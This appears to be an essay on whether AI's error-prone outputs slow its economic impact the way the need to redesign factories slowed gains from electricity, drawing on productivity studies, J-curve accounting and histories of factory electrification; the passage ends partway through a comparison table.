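# Whether unreliability slows AI's economic impact the way complements slowed electricity

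## What is being compared, and why does the answer matter?

Economists who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence often compare it to electricity. Electric motors were on sale for about forty years before they raised factory productivity, because most of the gain came only after owners had rebuilt their factories around them. Many economists expect AI to follow the same path, with years of spending and little gain until firms have reorganised. Some economists count AI's mistakes, which often look right, as a separate cause of delay. If these mistakes delay gains in the same way as the need to reorganise, electricity is a good guide to AI, but otherwise it may be a bad one.

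In late 2026 there was a wide gap between what AI could do and its effect on the economy. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, working with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted all of it.

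Progress in software has been nearly as striking. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly 12 hours, though the estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

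Little of this shows in the economy. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June, found only small effects on overall productivity growth. They think the recent rise in American productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. 高 (2026), in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of the executives said it had made no measurable difference to employment or productivity over three years. The executives who used AI tools did so for only an hour and a half a week on average, so light use may explain the survey results as much as any weakness in the tools.

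Productivity has two common measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a bakery buys a second oven and bakes more loaves per hour of work, its labour productivity rises, but its total factor productivity does not, because the oven accounts for the extra loaves. If the bakers rearrange the kitchen and get more loaves from the same oven and hours, both measures rise.

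Few of the economists in this debate think AI is a minor invention, and they disagree largely about when its economic effects will arrive. Carollo and colleagues class it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea by contrasting the light bulb with the dynamo. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but the extra growth stopped once every workplace had one. The dynamo added to growth for longer because it kept prompting new products and new ways of organising factories. The paper places generative AI with the dynamo, and adds that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies.

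### Two meanings of "complement"

Economies are usually said to absorb a new technology slowly because it has to wait for its complements. "Complement" has two meanings, and comparisons between AI and electricity tend to treat them as one.

In the factory example, a complement is something a firm must build, redesign or learn before it benefits from the new technology, such as a new layout, workflow or set of skills. Developing these complements is complementary investment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, call much the same thing "co-invention" and collect cases of it. In one case, hospitals that installed electronic medical records and could hire from a large local pool of health IT workers cut their costs after several years. Hospitals without such a pool still had substantially higher costs, and little benefit,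 six years after adoption.

A study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000 found a related pattern in the spread of the internet. Email and web browsing, which take little expertise, were somewhat more common outside big cities. Advanced systems for managing a company's resources, which take a lot of expertise, were more common in big cities, where firms could find that expertise. So different uses of a general-purpose technology can spread at quite different speeds, depending on how much each use requires a firm to build.

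Much of the spending on complements is intangible investment, which goes to assets without physical form, such as new processes and training. National accounts do not count most of it as investment. This omission can produce a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first understates and later overstates the gains from a new technology.

The other meaning of "complement" concerns the work itself. Suppose an office pays its suppliers in four steps: someone reads the invoice, matches it to an order, approves it and sends the money. AI might cut the reading from ten minutes to a second, but if the approval sits on a manager's desk for a day, the supplier still waits a day. And if the AI misreads the amount, the office will send the wrong sum even if it does the other three steps carefully. Tasks are complementary when one product needs all of them, so speeding up some leaves output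 limited by the rest, and a mistake in one can ruin the work done on the others.

A complementary investment, such as a new factory layout, may delay gains for years, but a firm pays for it largely once, and the delay ends when the work is done. A slow or faulty complementary task limits gains every time anyone does the job, until that task improves or drops out of the process.

AI's errors can create a need for complementary investments or complementary tasks. A company that designs an audit trail for AI-drafted payments is making a complementary investment, and a clerk who then spends four minutes checking each payment is doing a complementary task. The verification cost is the time and expertise needed to find out whether an AI output is right, which here means the clerk's four minutes and the training needed to check well. The claim that AI still lacks its complements could mean that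 firms are partway through rebuilding their operations or that a person still has to check every payment, and these problems have different remedies.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an AI system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system does it, and how bad its failures are.

A car that starts on four mornings out of five is capable of the drive to work, but its owner can't count on it and will book a taxi as a backup on the day of a flight. Predictability matters because an owner whose car failed only in frost could plan around the weather. Severity matters because a car that won't start in the driveway is a nuisance, while a car whose brakes sometimes fail on the motorway is too dangerous to drive, even if its failures are much rarer.

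The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The rate here was 50%, so the figure is closer to a measure of capability than of reliability. It is of little use to a firm that needs the job done properly 95% of the time.

AI's results in real workplaces are more uneven than its headline achievements. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its use of agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of work on their own, in research. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), at the research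 institute Epoch AI, gave six leading models real tasks from the institute's work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Three answers

There are three explanations for the delay. All of them include the fact that AI makes errors, but they differ on what kind of obstacle an error is.

One account treats errors as another missing complement. People have always worked with fallible tools and colleagues, using procedures for catching mistakes. For AI those procedures mostly do not exist yet, and institutions build them slowly. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, makes a version of this case. He describes a "verification tax". Wherever someone is accountable for the outcome, an AI output is only a draft, and the net gain is the time saved in drafting minus the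 time spent checking the result. His example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion full of fabricated citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The firm's own review missed the errors, and opposing counsel caught them.

Frey's remedy is to build records of where each claim came from, audit trails and clear standards of due diligence, and for regulators, insurers and courts to adapt. A federal judge in Texas, for example, now requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research. Such rules arrive slowly. Frey does see a difference from earlier technology, in that a spreadsheet could pass on a bad input but did not produce false arithmetic. Even so, his remedy resembles that of the factory owners, who rebuilt their organisations around the machine. If he is right, the delay will be long, and better models alone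 will shorten it only a little.

If errors are a flaw in the product, an AI developer can work on them directly and send an improved version to every customer at once, whereas the maker of an electric motor could do nothing about the layout of a customer's factory. Models have been improving quickly. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later the best measured figure had risen from about five hours to about twelve, and she called her forecasts much too conservative. Faisal, again citing The Information, says the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year. If errors shrink at a similar pace, the delay could end abruptly.

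For that to happen, progress on test tasks has to carry over to ordinary work, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizons he inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Firms would also have to use a dependable model without much reorganisation, and the electricity comparison implies that they could not.

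The remaining account puts less emphasis on the error rate itself than on how much work it takes to find errors. People could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because a computer could check its seventeen million lines, which are more than any person could read, and a faulty proof would have failed the check. Frey, whose verification tax supports the case for a long delay, also provides evidence for this account. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14% on average, in standardised work with answers that are fairly easy to judge. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The programmers used early-2025 tools, so the size of that slowdown is out of date, but the contrast between the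 two kinds of work may still hold.

Easy checking may also help by making models easier to train. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and so works best where a computer can tell success from failure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's latest tests found continued exponential progress in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. On this account the delay will be uneven, short in fields like mathematics and much of programming, and long wherever only an expert can tell a good answer from a plausible one. The overall delay depends on what share of the economy's work is easy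 to check, and on how often a quick, checkable task is tied to a slow one that is hard to check.

These accounts predict different things about firms. If the missing complement is a system for checking errors, a better model should change little at a company until it has built one. If errors are instead a product flaw, use should jump soon after error rates fall, whether or not a firm has reorganised. And if the main limit is how much work it takes to check AI's output, gains should vary more by type of work than by type of firm.

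### Takeoff speed and strategic stakes

The disagreement matters because the accounts lead to different forecasts of takeoff speed and strategic stakes. Takeoff speed is how quickly the world goes from AI with modest effects to AI that drives very rapid change. Strategic stakes are AI's consequences for the balance of power between states, for security and for human control of events.

If AI is missing a complement, as electricity was, its economic impact would come slowly. A forty-year delay like electricity's, counted from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, would last until the early 2060s. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, whom 高 quotes, says that major technologies usually need more than ten years to substantially affect the whole economy, which would put generative AI's effect in the 2030s. On either timetable, the change would show up gradually in economic statistics, and governments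 could see it coming.

Productivity figures would be a much poorer guide if errors are a flaw that developers can remove. Productivity growth might look ordinary until error rates fell below the level that firms will tolerate, then climb steeply. A government that waited for the climb to begin would have lost most of its time to prepare.

The uneven delay is the hardest to forecast because much depends on which fields go first. AI research is one candidate, since much of it consists of code and experiments whose results a computer can score. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's systems can already carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.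 If so, AI could have strategic consequences while hospitals and courts still work much as they did before. But research also involves choosing which direction to pursue, and it takes a long time to learn whether such a choice was right. OpenAI leaves these choices to people for now, and expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest.

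## Why did factories take forty years to gain from electricity?

The forty years run from the early 1880s to the 1920s. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and an American factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At the turn of the century, steam engines still supplied about 80% of machine-driving capacity in American manufacturing. Electric motors overtook steam by 1920 and reached about 78% of capacity in 1929. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the change using census figures and engineering journals of the time. He found that output per hour worked in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year after it. He explains the delay by how factories carried power from its source to their machines.

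### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the next step in making the product took place at the far end of the building.

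The whole network of shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were working. Estimates at the time were that turning the shafts alone took between about a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling that could let fire spread, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers. A broken line shaft stopped work in a whole room, and a broken engine could stop it throughout the factory. Workers also spent a good deal of time tightening belts and filling the oilers above the shafts, and a large plant often had thousands of oilers.

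The earliest electric factories kept their shafts and belts and replaced only the power source that turned them. In 1895 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University visited the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where one electric motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. Wires carried the electricity from a dam upriver, so the mill could use water power from a distance. But the looms still stood where the shafts allowed, the shafts turned all day, and a broken shaft stopped the looms in a room.

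Electric motors also didn't always save money. Electricity usually beat steam on cost when a firm needed only a little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but a large plant did better with a large steam engine. Printers and textile and clothing makers were among the first to switch, because their work needed cleanliness and a steady speed. Some owners switched to electric motors but kept their line shafts, as one shoe factory in Maine did until 1962.

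The next arrangement, group drive, replaced the long shafts with many short ones, each with its own motor and set of machines. In the early 1890s General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A manager could now shut down one shop while the others worked, or run one shop at night without turning every shaft in the plant. This flexibility and lower friction typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Buildings changed as well, because a short shaft could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been hard to drive with belts from a central engine. Firms grouped related operations in one shop, and a broken shaft stopped only that shop. But the machines in a group still had to line up along a shaft, which turned whenever any of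 them was in use.

Unit drive put a motor on every machine, which removed the shafts and saved the power used to turn them when idle. But most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. A motor that drives one machine has to meet that machine's peak demand. Ten machines seldom all work hard at once, so a single motor driving them needs much less capacity than their combined peak demand.

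Energy savings alone could not transform an industry because fuel or purchased power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost. Even a 25% cut in the coal bill lowered the total cost by no more than about 0.75%. The large gains came from changes that owners could make once the shafts were gone. They could arrange machines in the order in which the product needed them, so workers carried materials over shorter distances. Overhead cranes could use the space that belts had filled. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter, and some had skylights. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. A failed motor stopped only one machine, and a company could add a department without rehanging shafts or halting the rest of the factory.

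In 1901 Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports of the results, saying that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Such a gain cuts the labour and capital cost of each unit by roughly 17 to 23%, far more than a firm could save on coal. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have put in electric driving even if it had taken several times the power of the old system. These reports came from early enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and the average factory probably gained less.

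No one collected full figures on which factories used which kind of drive. Devine dated the spread of unit drive to the years after the First World War partly because engineers were still arguing over it. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer recommended group drive for many uses. Without full figures, the case that unit drive produced the large gains rests mostly on its engineering advantages and on its spread at about the time productivity began to rise quickly.

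### Old factories, dear power and slow learning

The economic historian Paul David brought this story into general economics with his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which he proposed as an explanation for why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. David noted that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Each share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated by about five percentage points a year in 1919–29, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

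David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show that the change was sudden. Manufacturers' total factor productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, a rise of 76% over the decade. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the decade before. David and Wright inferred a common cause, because separate inventions in separate industries would be unlikely to arrive all at once. They also found that manufacturers in nearly every industry began to need less capital for each unit of output, which reversed a long trend. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919 and then rose by about half in ten years. Lighter buildings and a faster flow of materials would have raised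 output per unit of capital.

David and Wright attribute the delay before 1919 mainly to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered mill can make cloth at a running cost of 10 cents a yard, and a new electric mill can make it for 8 cents, but repaying the cost of a new building adds 3 cents a yard. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so he chooses the electric mill, at 11 cents a yard instead of 13. The owner of the steam mill has already paid for his building, so he compares 10 cents with 11 and keeps what he has. He could add electric motors, and many owners did, but the old layout limited the gains. On this account, the delay lasted until enough old factories wore out or demand grew enough for owners to build new ones, as it did in the 1920s.

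Electricity also had to become cheaper. Utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, as steam turbines and long-distance transmission let a few large stations replace many small ones. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but in 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of their capacity from utilities.

Toolmakers and factory owners also had to learn how to use electric motors. Makers of machine tools had always built them with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. The engineer F. B. Duncan argued that year that the tools needed a complete redesign, yet a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Factory owners needed help too, and in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began offering to lend them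 motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reused his earlier term "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, for the habit of seeing a technology's distant future clearly while barely seeing the obstacles just ahead. He applied it to the electrical engineers of the early twentieth century. One of them, G. S. Dunn, was perfectly confident in 1904 that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines. He was right about the direction, but this method, known as unit drive, did not become the usual one until after the First World War.

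David and Wright attribute the productivity gains of the 1920s to changes in the labor market as well as to electricity. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States. The war interrupted this migration, and Congress then restricted it in 1921 and 1924. Industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Britain adopted factory electricity without the same changes in its workforce. Its manufacturers' total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–37, a much smaller improvement than the American one.

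Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, 2017) re-estimated American productivity for 1899–1941 using better data on the quality of labour. According to Damron (*Gains from Factory Electrification*, 2025), the published version of that work and David's 1990 article attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in 1919–29 to electrification. By these estimates, at least half of the growth came from something else, even in the decade when the gains from electricity were most visible.

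### Were owners waiting for new factories or for cheap power?

David worked mostly from national and industry totals, because the government's records of individual factories for these years no longer exist. Damron instead used the yearly reports that North Carolina's labour department published on the state's manufacturers. He linked the reports on 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Better-run mills might have electrified first, so he compared each mill before and after it electrified, and with mills that had not electrified in the same years. Electrification raised a mill's output per worker by about 10% and its total factor productivity by about 9%. Because the two gains are nearly equal, extra machines and extra power can explain only a little of the rise in output per worker. Damron credits most of that rise to better arrangement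 of the factory.

His comparison of partly and fully electrified mills supports that reading. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison is weaker than the first because it compares different mills, and the all-electric ones may have been newer or better managed. The reports also don't record whether a mill used group or unit drive. Still, the pattern is consistent with partial electrification bringing little gain.

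The same records also show how much established factories slowed the switch to electricity. After 1915 new mills overwhelmingly opened with electricity, while older ones kept their steam engines and water wheels. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power used by cotton mills in North Carolina, where the industry was young, and 41% in Massachusetts, where the mills were older. Location also mattered. Among factories in other industries, those within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to be electric than those more than 70 kilometres away, but those in between were not. Of the 19 mills that opened after 1919 without electricity, five were in towns where no mill had it.

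*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) argues that location explains much more of the delay than economists have recognised. It studies manufacturing in large urban US counties between 1890 and 1940. Some industries, such as iron and steel or ice-making, used a lot of power even before electricity, so cheap electricity should have helped them most. Electricity was cheaper in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. The study tests whether power-intensive industries pulled further ahead of other industries in those counties than elsewhere. This comparison removes the effect of anything that favoured a whole industry or a whole county, such as a good harbour.

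Fiszbein and colleagues found that by 1900, an industry with high energy needs (at the 75th percentile) near a hydroelectric plant had gained about 4% in labour productivity relative to one with low needs (at the 25th), beyond the difference elsewhere. This extra gain was about 11% by 1920 and stayed near that level until 1940. In 1880, before factories had electricity, there was no such difference. When the researchers compared industries across the whole country without regard to location, as earlier studies had mostly done, the gains did not appear until 1930. They conclude that the main obstacle was that electricity was expensive or unavailable in most places. Owners who could get it cheaply reorganised quickly, and within about ten years their industries had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider range of occupations.

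The finding seriously challenges the forty-year story, but it may concern a different gain from the one David described. Because the method compares counties and industries with one another, it cannot detect a gain they all shared, and the surge of the 1920s reached nearly every industry. The advantage of being near a dam stopped growing in 1920, just as the national surge was starting. The researchers also had figures on electricity use by industry and county only for 1920, so they inferred the effect in 1900 from distance to a power plant, at a time when electric motors provided less than 5% of factory power nationally. The two findings fit together most naturally if cheap power brought an early, moderate gain wherever it was available, and a larger one followed when firms in most places could build their factories around it.

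The length of the lag depends on when one starts counting. The productivity surge came nearly forty years after the first factory motor, but only a few years after utilities' prices began to fall steeply in 1914–17, and some of those were war years. Britain's experience fits the shorter count. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster in 1929–37 than in 1924–29.

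AI has no close counterpart to the 30-kilometre limit, since most firms with an internet connection can buy the same models as their largest competitors. If scarce power caused most of electricity's delay, forty years overstates how long a widely available technology needs. The problem of the old factory applies better to AI, and old knowledge can hold firms back as old buildings did. In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007), Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe model plants that become more productive as their staff learn to use a technology, so a firm that changes technology gives up what it has learned. With the learning rate matched to data on how American plants develop with age, the model reproduced the slow transition to electricity. In other cases, it produced a slow transition only when firms had built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology before the new one arrived.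 Law firms and hospitals plainly have a lot of such knowledge, much more than a company founded last year.

### Was electricity itself unreliable?

None of these explanations depends on electricity being unreliable. Damron lists the reasons economists have given for its slow spread, including the time people needed to learn it, technology that did not suit some industries, the price of purchased power and the difficulty of converting old factories. Unreliable supply is not among them, perhaps because the problem was small or because nobody has measured it. The historical evidence consists of scattered reports of failures and fires, with no good count of how often early factories lost power or how many owners delayed electrifying because they feared outages.

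The limited evidence suggests that motors made factories more dependable. A broken steam engine could stop an entire works, a broken group motor stopped one shop, and a broken unit motor stopped one machine. But David and Wright argue that electrified factories became more exposed to disruption in another way. Once materials flowed quickly from machine to machine, each task depended more closely on the others, so a delay or careless worker at one point could hold up the rest. They argue that employers therefore put a higher value on mature, reliable, long-term staff.

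The power supply sometimes failed. On 2 January 1890 a fire nearly destroyed Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York, and workers took 11 days to restore service, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. A factory that depended on such a station had good reason to keep its own generator. Devine gives other reasons why a large share of manufacturers made their own electricity in 1909. Large amounts of power from the young utilities were expensive or unavailable, and firms that had already bought generating equipment did not want to write it off. Some owners may also have worried about outages, but the share alone doesn't show how much that worry mattered compared with cost.

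Fire was the more obvious danger. Direct-current motors of the time gave off sparks, which could ignite lint in the air of a textile mill. In 1893 a General Electric salesman, S. B. Paine, bid to power a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, with alternating-current motors that did not spark. The owners accepted his bid even though it was the most expensive they received. So at least one group of buyers paid extra for a package that included greater safety, though they were also getting group drive and a cleaner mill.

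Insurers, who paid for the fires, organised much of the wider response. With their backing, the engineer William Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories. In 1897 insurers, engineers and the electrical industry produced the first National Electrical Code, a common set of rules for wiring. Frey wants insurers, regulators and courts to build a similar arrangement for AI.

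Both bodies were at work more than twenty years before the productivity surge, so the lack of safety standards cannot explain why the gains came only in the 1920s. Standards may still have helped electricity spread in the meantime, but no one seems to have estimated by how much. Electric drive also removed a fire risk, since factories no longer needed holes in their floors for belts. Devine says many manufacturers got lower fire insurance premiums after installing group drive, but his source is an 1898 publication by Westinghouse, which sold the motors.

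Modern data give a better idea of what an unreliable supply costs. *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (2016), by Hunt Allcott, Allan Collard-Wexler and Stephen O'Connell, studies factories in India, where utilities often cannot meet demand. Busy factories can themselves cause shortages, so the three economists used changes in hydroelectric supply, which depend on the water available and not on how well factories are doing. They estimated that shortages at India's average level cut an average plant's revenue by 5 to 10%. Productivity fell much less, because a plant that stops for an afternoon can keep most of its materials and use them later. Shortages hurt plants without generators most, and they hurt small firms more than large ones because large generators are cheaper per unit of power.

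Those losses are substantial, but outages are easy to notice. Everyone in a mill knows at once when the power goes off, and the cotton is still good when it comes back, so nobody has to inspect the finished cloth for errors. When an AI system misreads an invoice, nothing stops, and the firm finds out only if somebody checks. Outages therefore disrupt a factory much as a machine that sometimes stops would, and they require almost no extra checking. The Indian estimates also cover only factories that already used electricity, so they don't show how many American owners in 1905 kept their steam engines because the electricity supply was unreliable.

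## Why were computers, and now AI, slow to appear in productivity statistics?

David wrote about electric motors to explain a puzzle about computers. Solow (1987) described this puzzle in *We'd better watch out*, a review for the New York Times Book Review, writing, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Robert Solow had helped to create those statistics, and economists often call total factor productivity growth the "Solow residual" after a method he developed in the 1950s.

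The productivity figures behind his remark were poor. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the first rate and about 58 at the second. Total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2% to 0.3% a year. Syverson's August 2026 essay, *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts labour productivity growth at nearly 3% a year in 1995–2004, about 1.5% in the 2010s and about 2.2% since mid-2022. Firms had been buying computers for more than twenty years when the 1995–2004 boom began.

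Computers were slow to appear in productivity statistics partly because they made up a small share of the economy's capital. This is the first of the common explanations that Triplett (1999) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. If a tool helps with a tenth of a firm's work and cuts the time for that work by a fifth, the firm saves only 2% of its hours. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing fast, but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

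### Four explanations

Productivity growth slowed again after 2004, just as machine learning began to improve quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, a chapter by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, considers four explanations for why the improvements in technology did not show up in the statistics.

The most pessimistic explanation is false hopes. The technology may be worth less than its enthusiasts believe, as happened with the promise of electricity "too cheap to meter". Another explanation is mismeasurement, in which the gains are real but the statistics miss them, for example because people pay nothing for online maps. Syverson concluded in 2017 that such gains were probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

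Redistribution means that a few firms gain at the expense of others. If two shops each buy software that wins customers from the other, one may come out ahead, but the town buys no more than before and both shops have paid for the software. The remaining explanation, which the three economists favoured, is implementation lags. A technology takes time to spread, and firms take time to build what it needs, as factory owners did with electric motors. Optimists could therefore be right about the technology's future even if statisticians were right about the economy's past.

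The list has no separate category for a technology that makes mistakes. Permanent mistakes belong under false hopes, and mistakes that firms or developers can eventually deal with look like an implementation lag. The three economists' next paper opens with a remark by Alexander Kleiner, a robotics researcher who left academia for iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. He had found it much harder to build robots for millions of different homes than for the few settings where researchers usually test them. His complaint is largely about reliability, but the paper's theory is about investment.

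### How the J-curve works

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that implementation lags also distort the statistics. Suppose a firm produces 100 units a year and moves 5% of its workers from production to redesigning its processes. Output falls to 95 units, but the firm employs as many people as before, so its measured labour productivity falls by 5%.

The redesign the workers produced is an asset, though, just as a new office building would be. National accountants would count the building as output, but they mostly leave out intangible investments like a better process. If we value the redesign at the 5 units the firm gave up for it, true output is still 100.

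The next year the redesign is complete, the workers return to production and output rises to 110. Measured productivity jumps by 15.8%, because measured output rises from 95 to 110. True output has risen by only 10%, from 100 to 110. Even 10% overstates the growth in the firm's total factor productivity, because some of the extra output is the return on an asset the firm paid for the year before. Statisticians never recorded the asset, so they count its return as productivity.

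A whole economy goes through the same sequence when many firms invest at once. For a single type of capital, such as software, the paper's key equation comes to this:

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (gI − gK)

Both growth rates on the left are for total factor productivity. The multiplier m is the stock market value of each dollar of visible capital, s is visible investment in that capital as a share of output, gI is the growth rate of that investment, and gK is the growth rate of the capital stock. If investors value a dollar of a firm's software at ten dollars, the model treats the other nine as hidden assets that the firm built around the software, such as training and new procedures.

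Suppose m is 10, software investment is 2% of output, and investment grows by 10% a year while the capital stock grows by 5%. The right-hand side is 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.009, so the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 3% while the capital stock still grows by 5%, the difference between the two rates becomes negative and the statistics overstate productivity growth by nearly 0.4 points. When investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms still make a lot of hidden investment.

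This is why the three economists found almost no distortion from research and development. Firms spend heavily on it, and the market valued each dollar spent at two to three dollars, but the spending had been steady for decades. Software investment was still growing fast, so its hidden assets held down measured productivity. Growth in hardware investment had slowed, and by 2016 the statistics were slightly overstating productivity growth as a result.

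In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017, once they counted the hidden assets that went with computer hardware and software. Syverson now concludes from this work that a J-curve's low phase can last well over a decade.

Correcting for hidden assets does not explain why growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 draft, measured total factor productivity grew by 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 and by 0.40% in 2005–17. Counting the hidden assets raised these figures to 2.53% and 0.85%, which made the slowdown larger, because firms had been building such assets in the boom years too. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, also found that official figures for the 2010s somewhat understated productivity growth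 in the advanced economies they studied. They are more inclined to think that the slowdown was partly a measurement error.

The 2018 draft also estimates how much hidden investment in AI would explain the slowdown in American growth. GDP grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, which came to about $107 billion of missing output in 2017. Companies had visibly invested $26–39 billion in AI the year before. For AI to account for all the missing output, hidden investment had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times the visible kind. The three economists thought this plausible because an earlier study had found a higher ratio for computers, but they did not measure whether firms had made the hidden investment. They also doubted that AI spending before 2017 was large enough to matter much.

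### What a dip cannot show

A fall in measured productivity fits the J-curve, but it fits several less favorable explanations equally well. The table shows the yearly output of three firms, each of which takes 5% of its workers out of production because of AI.

| What the firm does | Before | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigns its processes, and the redesign pays | 100 | 95 | 110 |
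| Redesigns its processes, and the technology disappoints | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Redesigns nothing, and corrects the AI's errors until a better model arrives | 100 | 95 | 110 |

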